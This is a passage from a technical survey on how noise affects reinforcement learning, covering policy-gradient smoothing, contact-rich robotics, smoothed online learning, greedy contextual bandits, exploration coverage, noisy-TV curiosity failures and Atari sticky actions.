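and the same exponent applies to changes in the policy's parameters. An exponent below 1 allows curves that are infinitely steep everywhere, so that no gradient exists for a learner to follow. A bound that allows such curves does not prove that they occur, but there are examples. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, cite the rule that replaces $x$ by $4x(1-x)$ at each step and pays a reward of $x$. For every discount factor from 0.5 up to 1, its value function has no slope at any point.

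Wang and colleagues also plotted landscapes for simulated machines by changing a policy's parameters in very small steps. For a single pendulum, the curve was nearly straight. For the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum, it became more jagged as $\gamma$ rose, and at 0.99, the most common setting, it had no discernible slope. The plots add up only the first 1,000 rewards, and a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth, so a gradient exists even there, but it is of little use for predicting the effect of a step of practical size.

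### Policy gradients and the heat equation

Learning often works on such machines anyway, and policy noise is one reason. A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise the expected return. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the policy usually computes a mean action $\mu$ and adds Gaussian noise. If $Q(a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in some state, the method climbs the averaged curve

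$$L(\mu,s^2)=\mathbb{E}\big(Q(\mu+w)\big)$$

and this curve has a slope even where $Q$ has none.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that $L$ solves the heat equation, which describes how temperature $u$ spreads along a rod:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial\mu^2}$$

The jagged function $Q$ is the initial temperature, and the variance $s^2$ is the elapsed time $t$. Substituting a wave $c(t)\sin(k\mu)$ into the heat equation gives $c'=-k^2c/2$, so the wave decays by a factor of $e^{-k^2t/2}$, which matches the one above. Wang and colleagues print $e^{-k^2t}$, which is inconsistent with their own equation and overstates the decay, but their argument doesn't depend on the missing factor of $1/2$.

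The analogy also explains why the noise is hard to remove afterwards. Most users want a policy without random twitches, so they reduce $s$ toward zero, which amounts to running the heat equation backward. Heat flow destroys information, and reversing it magnifies every error. Restoring a wave of frequency 50 that noise of 0.1 has smoothed away requires multiplying it by about 270,000, along with any error in the estimate at that frequency. As the noise shrinks, the landscape becomes jagged again, and small differences between runs can lead to very different policies.

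So an intermediate amount of noise should work best. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot, to stand still, with five runs at each of four noise levels. Training succeeded with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, and failed with 0.005 and 5. At the lowest level, the landscape stayed nearly as jagged as without noise. At the highest, the averaged landscape barely resembled the real one and the gradient estimates were noisier, but the experiment doesn't separate these two causes. In the runs with noise of 0.05, the policy reached a region where the landscape was smooth even without noise, presumably because a hopper that stands still is no longer chaotic.

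### When smoothing removes the best solution

The same averaging can erase a good policy. A quadrotor restricted to a plane has two propellers, which must push equally hard or the craft flips over. Wang and colleagues started training from the best possible policy, computed with a standard method from control theory. With policy noise of 0.1, performance collapsed after a single round of updates and never recovered. The optimum was a narrow spike, and averaging removed it from the landscape. They kept the noise level fixed, so the spike might have remained with less noise.

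A numerical example shows how the ranking of two solutions can flip. Let one payoff be a bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width 0.1, and the other a hill of height 0.5 and width 2, where width means the standard deviation of the bell. Gaussian noise turns a bell of height $h$ and width $b$ into a lower and wider bell with height

$$\frac{h\,b}{\sqrt{b^2+s^2}}$$

With $s=0.5$, the peak scores $0.1/\sqrt{0.26}\approx 0.20$ and the hill scores $1/\sqrt{4.25}\approx 0.49$. An agent trained with this noise therefore learns to choose the hill, and gets 0.5 instead of 1 once the noise is gone. The hill scores higher than the peak whenever $s$ is above about 0.17. Lowering the noise gradually may not help, because if the peak is far away, an agent already on top of the hill finds nothing better nearby.

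If the return changes gradually enough with the policy's parameters, there is a limit to how much return is lost by optimizing the noise-averaged version instead. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the common practice of training with noise and then removing it. Suppose that the return never changes by more than $L$ per unit change in the parameters, and that noise of size $s$ affects each of $d$ parameters. The noise moves the parameters by at most $s\sqrt d$ on average, so the averaged return is within $Ls\sqrt d$ of the true one, and the policy that looks best under noise is at most $2Ls\sqrt d$ worse than the best policy. With 100 parameters, $s=0.01$ and $L=1$, the difference is at most 0.2. Less noise tightens this limit but can slow learning or leave it stuck at a poor local optimum. The guarantee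 doesn't cover landscapes that are fractal or have jumps, where smoothing is most useful, because they have no finite $L$.

### Entropy with exact gradients

Exploration is the usual explanation for why policy noise helps. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) separated exploration from the noise's effect on the landscape. They used a 5-by-5 grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. The grid was small enough that they could calculate the gradient exactly, without collecting data. About 25% of random starting policies still ended up at the smaller reward.

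They then added a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, and reduced it to zero during training. None of the starting policies ended at the smaller reward any more. Better data can't explain this, because the learner had perfect information with and without the bonus. In the original landscape, a valley of poor policies lay on the straight line between the two solutions, but it disappeared with the bonus and a more random policy. The bonus also rewards the agent directly for being random, in addition to averaging over actions. The experiment therefore shows that changing the landscape can help, but not that averaging alone would have been enough.

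Ahmed and colleagues also varied the noise directly, on simulated robots and without a bonus. On Hopper and Walker, two robots that can easily fall over, the final policies trained with more noise received 2 to 8 times as much reward as those trained with a standard deviation of 0.1, even though the researchers switched off the noise before measuring. Learning on these two robots also worked with steps ten times as large when the standard deviation was 1 instead of 0.1, as expected on a smoother landscape. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, final rewards were similar at all noise levels, and the measured curvature of the landscape barely changed with the noise. That noise helped little where it barely changed the curvature supports the smoothing explanation. But these experiments estimated gradients from sampled runs, so better exploration may have contributed to the gains, and five runs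 per setting allow only rough comparisons.

### Contact in robotics

Robots meet jumps like the one at $x=0$ whenever they touch something. A thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it, and a foot either grips or slips. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) lists three benefits of adding noise in such tasks: it removes small local optima, gives flat regions a slope, and steers the learner away from cliffs. In one example, a ball has to transfer as much momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. The payoff rises up to the point where the ball misses, but the averaged payoff peaks at a safe distance before that point.

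Whether a learner benefits depends on how it estimates the slope. Some simulators can compute exact derivatives, and averaging these over many noisy runs seems like the obvious method. On the step payoff it fails completely. The derivative is zero at every point except the edge, which a random sample practically never hits, so the average is zero however many samples the learner takes. The samples also agree perfectly, which makes the wrong answer look reliable. The alternative uses only payoffs, weighting each one by the noise that produced it:

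$$F'(x)=\frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+w)\,w\big)$$

At the edge of the step, the noise is positive in half of the samples, and the expectation is $0.4s$. Dividing by $s^2$ gives $0.4/s$, the correct slope.

Replacing the jump with a very steep ramp doesn't solve the problem in practice. Suppose the derivative is 1,000 in one sample out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. Its average is 1, but 90% of 100-sample batches contain only zeros. In a task where a paddle had to bounce balls toward a target, Suh and colleagues found that a policy trained with exact derivatives still missed many balls, while one trained on payoffs alone succeeded.

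Researchers disagree about how much this matters on larger problems. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) confirmed the failures on most of the original small tasks. They then trained simulated robots, including Hopper and the four-legged Ant, with contacts 50 and 10 times as stiff as in an earlier study. A mixture of both estimates, weighted toward whichever varied less between samples, worked well on both robots without any special check for jumps. On these robots, random scatter in the estimates seems to be a bigger obstacle than hidden jumps. Estimates from payoffs alone did poorly on Ant, so ignoring derivatives doesn't always help.

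Engineers now add such noise on purpose and try to limit its side effects. *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022) describes a planner that made a legged robot called Solo lift a foot off the ground when noise was added, but failed without it. The noise has to shrink as planning proceeds, or the plan will not settle on a true local optimum. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) applies the noise only at stiff contacts and leaves the rest of the simulation exact. The benefit comes from having a smoother function, which can also be obtained without randomness. Suh and colleagues mention replacing the contact physics with a smooth formula.

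### A threshold that an adversary can exploit

In the theory of prediction, a little randomness can make a hopeless problem easy. A learner sees numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time, and has to predict whether each lies above or below a hidden threshold. An adversary who may choose both the numbers and the answers starts with 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong, which leaves half of the range for the threshold. The adversary can repeat this forever, each time presenting the midpoint of the remaining range. After 30 rounds the learner has made 30 errors, yet thresholds within an interval about a billionth wide still fit every answer.

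In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) study an adversary that picks a probability distribution for each number rather than the number itself. The distribution's density can be at most $1/\sigma$ times that of the uniform distribution, so with $\sigma=0.1$ it must spread over at least a tenth of the range. The chance that a number falls in an interval of width $v$ is then at most $v/\sigma$. Once the learner has narrowed the threshold down to an interval of width 0.001, each new number has at most a 1% chance of falling inside it.

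For a single number, an arbitrarily small shift of the learner's threshold can turn a correct answer into an error. Averaging over the adversary's distribution again smooths out such jumps, so a shift of $v$ changes the average error rate by at most $v/\sigma$. The learner can therefore consider only a fine grid of thresholds instead of infinitely many, favoring those that have done well so far.

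The difficult part of the proof concerns an adversary who watches the learner and adapts. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine drawing $k$ uniformly random numbers in each round so that the adversary's number is almost always among them. In each round, it is missing with probability at most $(1-\sigma)^k$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $k=200$, the probability that it is missing in at least one of 10,000 rounds is below one in 100,000. Uniform numbers rarely cluster in the gaps of the grid, so the adversary's numbers, which are almost always a subset of them, rarely do either.

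Over $T$ rounds, the learner's regret, here its errors in excess of those of the best fixed threshold, is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{Td\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}}+d\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1. With 10,000 rounds and $\sigma=0.1$, the regret is about 350, ignoring constants. By comparison, a learner with predictable answers would make 10,000 errors against a perfectly precise adversary. Making the adversary a thousand times more precise than $\sigma=0.1$ raises the regret only to about 450.

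A learner can make few errors and still compute slowly. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) notes that the algorithms behind such bounds were inefficient. The learner also has an advantage over most agents because it finds out the right answer after every round, whatever it predicted.

### Noise in the world and noise in the policy

The adversary's unsteady aim is environment noise, while the experiments on the hopper, the quadrotor and the grid used policy noise. Applying their results to dice assumes that the two kinds of noise work alike. They are identical when a motor adds a random error $w$ to every action, because the expected return is then $\mathbb{E}(Q(\mu+w))$, the same formula as for a policy that adds the error itself. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) treats the line between agent and environment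 as the modeler's choice.

Harder and Peitz prove more generally that if Gaussian noise disturbs the state at every step, and the reward is bounded and smooth, then the value function has a slope everywhere, however small the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 turns the fractal curve of the rule $4x(1-x)$ into a smooth one, but the smooth curve can still be steep. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, values range from 0 to 5, so by the $0.4/s$ rule the future rewards can contribute a slope of up to $0.8\times5\times0.4/0.01=160$.

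The two kinds of noise differ once training is over. An agent trained with policy noise may have settled on the wrong solution, as with the peak and the hill. But if the world itself shifts every action by about 0.5, the agent is right to prefer the hill.

Environment noise also complicates learning in a way that policy noise need not. In a deterministic environment, an agent can learn values by minimizing the squared difference between its estimate for one state and the reward plus its estimate for the next. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* describes this method as always convergent. When the next state is random, the squared difference also includes the spread of the next estimates, which the agent can reduce by making those estimates falsely similar. So environment noise may smooth the value function while ruling out the simplest safe way to learn it. Ahmed and colleagues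 used deterministic simulated robots and left open how environment noise affects the landscape.

### Graded results without dice

The argument for dice also assumes that deterministic games have jagged values. That is true of perfect play, but self-play programs such as AlphaZero learn from imperfect play. In the counter game, suppose that each player's hand slips 20% of the time and takes the other number of counters, except when only one is left. Working upward from the end of the game gives these chances of winning for the player about to move:

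| Counters left | Perfect play | 1% slips | 20% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The jumps shrink with distance from the end, because more slips can still happen. The difference between nine and ten counters falls from 1 to 0.21. The numbers are the same if nobody's hand slips but both players choose the other move 20% of the time. So a deterministic game between erratic players has the same graded values as a game with chance built in.

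The equivalence fades as the players improve. When players err 1% of the time, the difference between nine and ten counters is back to 0.93. Slips in the environment would stay at 20% however well the players understood the game. The dice therefore still have an advantage, though a narrower one, and it matters most for a program that is already strong.

Weak play alone doesn't produce values between 0 and 1 either. If both players are fixed and deterministic, each position is worth 0 or 1. Intermediate values require results that vary, through random moves or changing opponents. A network that can't distinguish two positions also averages over them, much like an agent that can't observe the full state.

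Smaller jumps also shrink the difference between good and bad moves, which makes them harder to tell apart. With ten counters and perfect play afterward, taking one wins and taking two loses, so a single game of each is enough to show which is better. With 20% slips, trying to take one wins 58% of the time and trying to take two wins 41%, so it takes about 70 games of each to be reasonably sure.

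Whether a function is jagged also depends on the inputs. The values under perfect play are trivial for a network to learn if it receives the remainder after dividing the number of counters by three. With that input, smoothing can't help, and the slips only add noise to the results.

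## When chance does the exploring

A smooth value function is easier to fit, but an agent also needs data from the situations that matter. In a deterministic environment, a *greedy* agent, which always takes the action that currently looks best, sees few different situations because it keeps repeating itself. Randomness in the environment puts such an agent in situations it did not choose, as the dice did with TD-Gammon.

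Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and one time in ten the environment carries out the action the agent did not choose. At least one such slip then occurs in $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%, of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, each of the 20 possible slips occurs alone about 14 times. Each particular pair of slips occurs once or twice, and each trio about once in 6,000 episodes. The agent therefore gets plenty of data on courses of action close to its own.

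Random slips give an agent almost no help in finding long, precise sequences of actions. If a reward requires ten particular slips in a row, each with probability 0.1, the probability of the whole sequence is $0.1^{10}=10^{-10}$, so the agent would need about ten billion attempts. An agent that tossed a fair coin for every action would find the same sequence about once in 1,024 attempts.

### Measuring coverage

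Theorists measure coverage by comparing the data with what a good policy would do. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines the *single-policy concentrability coefficient*, which for the best policy is

$$C^{*}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{*}(s,a)$ is how often the best policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $d^{b}(s,a)$ is how often that pair occurs in the data. The coefficient is 1 if the data come from the best policy. It is infinite if the best policy uses a state-action pair that never occurs in the data. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), consistent improvement from the data alone is then impossible.

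Suppose the agent's policy differs from the best one at just one of the 20 steps. Without slips, the better action never appears in the data, so the coefficient is infinite. With slips, the better action occurs 10% of the time at that step, compared with 90% under the best policy, which is also subject to slips, so the coefficient is 9. If the policies differ at two steps, and the state depends on all earlier actions, it is $9^2=81$. If they differ at ten, it is about 3.5 billion. This assumes that the data show which action the environment carried out. If the agent records only the actions it intended, it can learn where a slip leads but not which action to choose to get there.

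An older coefficient depends directly on how noisy the environment is. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, analyzed an algorithm that repeatedly fits a value function to sampled states and uses the result to compute the next one. Errors can grow from one round to the next, and one of their bounds limits the damage by means of

$$C_\mu=\max_{s,a,s'}\frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}$$

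where $\mu$ is the distribution of the sampled states. With 100 states sampled equally often, $C_\mu$ is 100 if every action leads to one certain state, and 10 if every action leads to any of ten states with equal probability. As Munos and Szepesvári put it, "The noisier the dynamics, the smaller the constant." In a continuous state space, a deterministic environment makes it infinite, though they also give a weaker condition that such environments can meet.

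This is a weaker argument for noise than it seems. The algorithm uses a simulator that can start from any state, so noise limits its errors but does not help it explore. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even if some distribution of data would cover an environment well, an agent that does not know this distribution has to explore deliberately. And $C_\mu$ reaches its minimum of 1 only when every action leads to the same random mix of states, so the agent cannot affect what happens next.

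### Greedy choices with varied patients

Tasks where actions affect only the immediate reward are called *contextual bandits*. For example, a doctor notes each patient's features (the *context*) and chooses a treatment (an *arm*). The choice does not affect which patient comes next, so the doctor never needs a long, precise sequence of actions.

If all patients are alike, noise in the outcomes can still make greedy choice fail. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B 40%, and the doctor tries each once. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A fails and B works. A's observed success rate is then zero and B's stays above zero, so a greedy doctor never tries A again.

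Variation among patients can keep a doctor from settling on one drug too early. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) assumes that each arm's expected reward is a linear function of the context, $X^\top\beta_i$, with unknown weights $\beta_i$. Suppose the arms are two drugs and there is one feature, equal to $+1$ for half of the patients and $-1$ for the rest. If the current estimates favor one drug for the first group, they favor the other drug for the second. Both drugs therefore keep getting patients, and both estimates keep improving, even though the doctor always prescribes the drug that looks better for each patient.

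The general condition, *covariate diversity*, requires a number $\lambda_0>0$ such that for every vector $u$

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big(XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u\ge 0\}\big)\Big)\ge\lambda_0$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In other words, if a line (or plane) through the origin divides the contexts in two, each side must contain enough patients, and they must vary in every direction. If no context is longer than $x_{\max}$, a greedy agent with two arms chooses each at least a fraction $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of the time. With the further assumption that contexts don't crowd around the point where the arms are equally good, Bastani and colleagues prove that the regret after $T$ patients grows only as $\log T$, which is the best possible rate.

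The condition fails if one feature is the same for everyone, because a drug can then appear worse for every patient and stop being chosen. This is a serious restriction, since models often include such a constant to represent a drug's average effect. The guarantee also fails with three drugs. If their estimated weights on a single feature are $-1$, 0 and 1, the drug with weight 0 never looks best, even if its true weight is 2. In these cases, greedy choice succeeds only with some probability. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed Greedy-First, an algorithm that chooses greedily until a statistical test indicates that its estimates are not converging, and only then begins to explore.

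A little noise in the contexts can provide enough exploration for a greedy agent. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern et al., 2018) studies a model in which an adversary picks the contexts and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then perturbs them. If all arms share the same $d$ weights, a greedy agent with no initial data has a regret of at most about $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving $\sigma$ quadruples the bound. If each arm has its own weights, the agent first needs some observations of every arm, though the number required does not depend on $T$. Without these observations, regret grows in proportion to $T$ with constant probability in some simple cases.

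*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when greedy choice succeeds if the set of possible reward functions is finite. It fails when there is a *decoy*, a false reward function whose best arm is not really the best but pays exactly what the false function predicts. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that treatment B cures 40% of patients but wrongly believes that treatment A cures 30%, when A actually cures more than B. The results from B match the doctor's beliefs, so the doctor keeps choosing B. When there is no decoy, any reasonable algorithm succeeds, so greedy choice succeeds only on easy problems.

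Almost all linear bandits without contexts have decoys, but those with sufficiently diverse contexts don't. If the agent knows only that similar contexts and arms have similar rewards, however, greedy choice again fails in almost all cases. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that success appears to require both diverse contexts and a reward function described by a fixed set of parameters. Failure here means a positive, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck forever. In practice, greedy choice often does well. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which it beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

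### Features from Gaussian noise

Noise of a known form can also help an agent generalize from the states it has visited, so that it needs to visit fewer of them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Free Lunch from the Noise*, considered environments in which the next state is $s'=f(s,a)+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the state is a single number, the probability density of $s'$ is proportional to

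$$e^{-(s'-f)^2/2\sigma^2}=\mathbb{E}_{\omega,b}\big(\sqrt2\cos(\omega f+b)\,\cdot\,\sqrt2\cos(\omega s'+b)\big)$$

where $\omega$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sigma$ and $b$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. The product on the right equals $\cos(\omega(s'-f))+\cos(\omega(s'+f)+2b)$. The second term averages to zero because $b$ is uniform. The first averages to the left-hand side, by the same formula for $\mathbb{E}(\cos kw)$ that governs the smoothing of waves.

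Each product has one factor that depends only on the current state and action and another that depends only on the next state. Averaging the future value over all next states therefore gives

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\omega,b}\big(v(\omega,b)\,\sqrt2\cos(\omega f(s,a)+b)\big)$$

where the weights $v$ depend on the policy but not on $s$ or $a$. The action values of every policy are thus linear in the same set of waves, and theory provides efficient ways to plan and explore when values are linear in known features. More noise also means lower frequencies. A typical $\omega$ is about 100 for $\sigma=0.01$ and about 10 for $\sigma=0.1$, so fewer waves should be enough for a good approximation.

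The agent still has to learn $f$, and noise does not replace exploration. Ren and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible $f$ given its data so far, follows the best policy for that $f$ during an episode, and then updates its beliefs. Their algorithm outperformed leading methods on simulated robots. But the standard simulator for such tasks is deterministic once an episode has started, so these results are better evidence for the algorithm than for any benefit from environmental noise.

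### When random exploration is enough

In the worst case, such as a long version of the combination lock, random exploration is hopeless. But popular algorithms such as PPO, a policy gradient method, and DQN, which learns the values of actions, explore largely at random and often succeed.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) compiled 155 deterministic environments small enough to list every state. These were 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games, and 33 grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. For every action, they calculated the expected reward if the agent took it and then acted at random for the rest of the episode. In 104 of the environments, always taking the action with the highest expected reward by this measure was optimal. PPO solved 80 of these 104 within five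 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

This is plausible when being closer to a goal makes an agent more likely to stumble on it. It fails on a narrow bridge. An agent that moves at random afterward would fall off, so the values are higher for a longer, safer route. A few steps of lookahead may be enough in such cases.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended this idea to noisy environments. Let $Q^1$ be the action values of the random policy, and let each further round look one step ahead:

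$$Q^{i+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big(\max_{a'}Q^{i}(s',a')\Big)$$

Suppose that acting greedily on $Q^k$ is optimal, and let $\Delta_k$ be the smallest difference, over all states and steps, between the best value and the next best. With $A$ actions to choose from, the *stochastic effective horizon* is then

$$\bar H=\min_k\Big(k+\log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}\Big)$$

The amount of experience needed grows roughly as $A^{\bar H}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar H$ is the effective horizon. Suppose the combination lock has ten steps and four actions, and is simplified so that the complete sequence always gives a reward of 1 and any other gives nothing. Choosing greedily on $Q^1$ is optimal, but the right first action is worth only $4^{-9}$ more than the others if the remaining actions are random, so $k=1$ gives $1+18=19$. Looking all ten steps ahead raises this difference to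 1 and gives 10, the minimum over $k$, so the agent needs about $4^{10}$, or roughly a million, attempts. If each correct action instead gave its own reward of 0.1, the effective horizon would be $1+\log_4 100\approx 4.3$, and the agent would need only about $4^{4.3}\approx 400$ attempts.

To test the idea, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues built an algorithm called SQIRL that learns a policy for one step of the episode at a time:

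1. It collects episodes by following what it has learned for the earlier steps and acting at random from then on.
2. It trains a neural network on these episodes to predict the total remaining reward from the state and action. This replaces averaging over repeated visits, since in a noisy environment the same state may never recur.
3. It applies $k-1$ rounds of lookahead, each by fitting the network again.
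4. It fixes the greedy choice for the current step and moves on to the next.

The researchers ran SQIRL on the same 155 environments with sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values achieved at least 95% of the optimal return. Within five million steps, PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76 and SQIRL 69. An earlier algorithm that learns a fixed sequence of actions solved only 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. In environments that two algorithms both solved, the rank correlation between the numbers of steps they needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

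The researchers gave SQIRL an advantage by tuning $k$ and the number of episodes for each environment. Even so, the match is good evidence that PPO and DQN succeed mainly where random exploration followed by a little lookahead is enough. It does not show that noise helped them. PPO solved 95 of the environments without sticky actions and 96 with them. The two studies used slightly different criteria for success, and similar totals can hide changes in individual environments, but there is no sign of an overall benefit.

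### Curiosity and the noisy television

Noise can make exploration worse for agents that seek out surprises. When rewards are rare, researchers often give the agent an extra reward for curiosity, equal to the error of its predictions about what happens next. A new room then gives a high reward until the agent has learned what it looks like. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) explain in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that in a random environment this reward never falls to zero, but converges to the entropy of the outcome, the part that no amount of data makes predictable. A screen with 100 pixels that turn black or white at random gives 100 bits of surprise at every step, forever, and an agent can get stuck in front of it, which is known as the *noisy-TV problem*.

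Researchers have confirmed in many settings that randomness can mislead curiosity-driven agents. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that curiosity based on raw prediction error failed completely in a world with some random cells, and that a crude measure of learning progress could do worse than acting at random. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a grid world contained a noisy television. PPO with a common curiosity bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent exploring toward a goal. It also visited 91% of all states, against 36% for the other agent, when states with different pictures on the screen were counted separately. Yet its success rate dropped slightly more than the other agent's. Visiting more states helps only if they include ones that the best policy would visit.

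The problem also affects programs that choose what other agents train on. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) trained a "teacher" to pick environments for its students. In hide-and-seek, every training run reached the most advanced strategies when the teacher was rewarded for students' errors in predicting their own future rewards, compared with a quarter of runs when environments were chosen at random. In a maze with unpredictable rewards, the same kind of teacher tended to favor environments where there was nothing to learn. Rewarding the teacher for disagreement between two networks that predict the same student's rewards was much more robust, because both networks converge to the same average even when individual outcomes stay random.

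Other remedies try to separate what an agent has not yet learned from what it can never predict. Jarrett and colleagues let the model infer the random part of an outcome afterward, such as the number on a die, and reward only the error that remains once the model has this information. With sticky actions, this improved on the original method in hard Atari games. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for improvement in its predictions:

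$$r^{\text{curiosity}}=\mathbb{E}(\log \text{error before the last update})-\log \text{error now}$$

If an update halves the error, the reward is about 0.69. On a noisy screen, the error stays the same, so the average reward is zero. The method explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than its competitors, but Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. *CIG* (2026) tests agents on a difficult version of the noisy television, with a picture they can change at will but cannot predict.

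A greedy learner of backgammon does not have this problem, because surprise brings it no reward.

### Noise that an agent can supply itself

If noise helps by making the data more varied, an agent could get the same benefit by sometimes acting at random. This is true of noise that makes the agent's actions slip, because deliberate deviations produce the same data.

An agent can even choose a better kind of noise. Independent random steps tend to cancel, so an agent that moves left or right at random stays near its starting point. Sticky actions with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action would carry it about 29% further over a long walk, but the agent could get the same effect by repeating actions itself. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) summarizes studies of such persistent noise in continuous control. Intermediate persistence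 worked best, though the ideal amount depended on the type of algorithm.

An agent can't imitate chance events that its actions could never bring about. If each episode of the combination lock begins at a random point along the correct path, one in ten starts at the last step, where the agent needs at most four tries to find the right action. Once it knows that action, it can learn the one before, and it masters the whole lock within a few hundred episodes. Each correct action now occurs in at least one episode in 40 even if the agent acts at random, so the concentrability coefficient falls from about a million to at most 40. A programmer who can reset the environment can arrange these random starts, but the agent can't produce them by randomizing its own choices.

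The variety of patients in a contextual bandit is also outside the agent's control, and it can make deliberate experiments unnecessary. A doctor who experiments at random knowingly gives some people a treatment that looks worse. Bastani and colleagues and Kannan and colleagues both cite this as a reason to study greedy choice. When the patients vary enough, the doctor can learn while giving each of them the treatment that currently looks best.

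## Atari, sticky actions and memorized solutions

An *open-loop policy* is a fixed sequence of actions that ignores observations, while a *closed-loop policy* responds to what the agent observes. If the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, the best open-loop policy scores as much as the best closed-loop one, because the agent can run the closed-loop policy once, record its actions and replay them. In the counter game, if the pile always starts at ten and the opponent always replies the same way, a memorized list of moves wins as reliably as the rule about multiples of three.

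This became a practical problem with the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software from 2013 that lets agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games. The console had no source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that programmers often used a number generator that advanced with every frame, including those on the title screen. People took different amounts of time to start playing, so their games differed. But in the original ALE, every game began in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result.

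### The Brute

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It stores every history it has encountered, meaning every sequence of actions and observations since the start of a game, as a path in a branching tree. After each game it works backward from the end and updates the value of each action $a$ after each history $h$:

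$$\hat q(h,a)=r+\max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed, $h'$ is the history one step later, and untried actions count as minus infinity. In a deterministic game, $\hat q$ is a score that the Brute can always get again. It therefore replays its best game so far, with an occasional random action. If a random action at the 400th decision leads to a higher final score, the new sequence becomes the one to replay. Random actions become rarer at points that the Brute has often visited, so it gradually settles on an opening and tries random actions mostly later in the game.

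The method works because single actions matter little in most Atari games, so a random change rarely ruins a good run. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### A quarter of the actions arrive late

To defeat this strategy, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at step $t$, the environment carries out

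$$A_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it carried out one step earlier. The usual stickiness $\varsigma$ is 0.25. A new action then takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* for the ALE, 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no delay.

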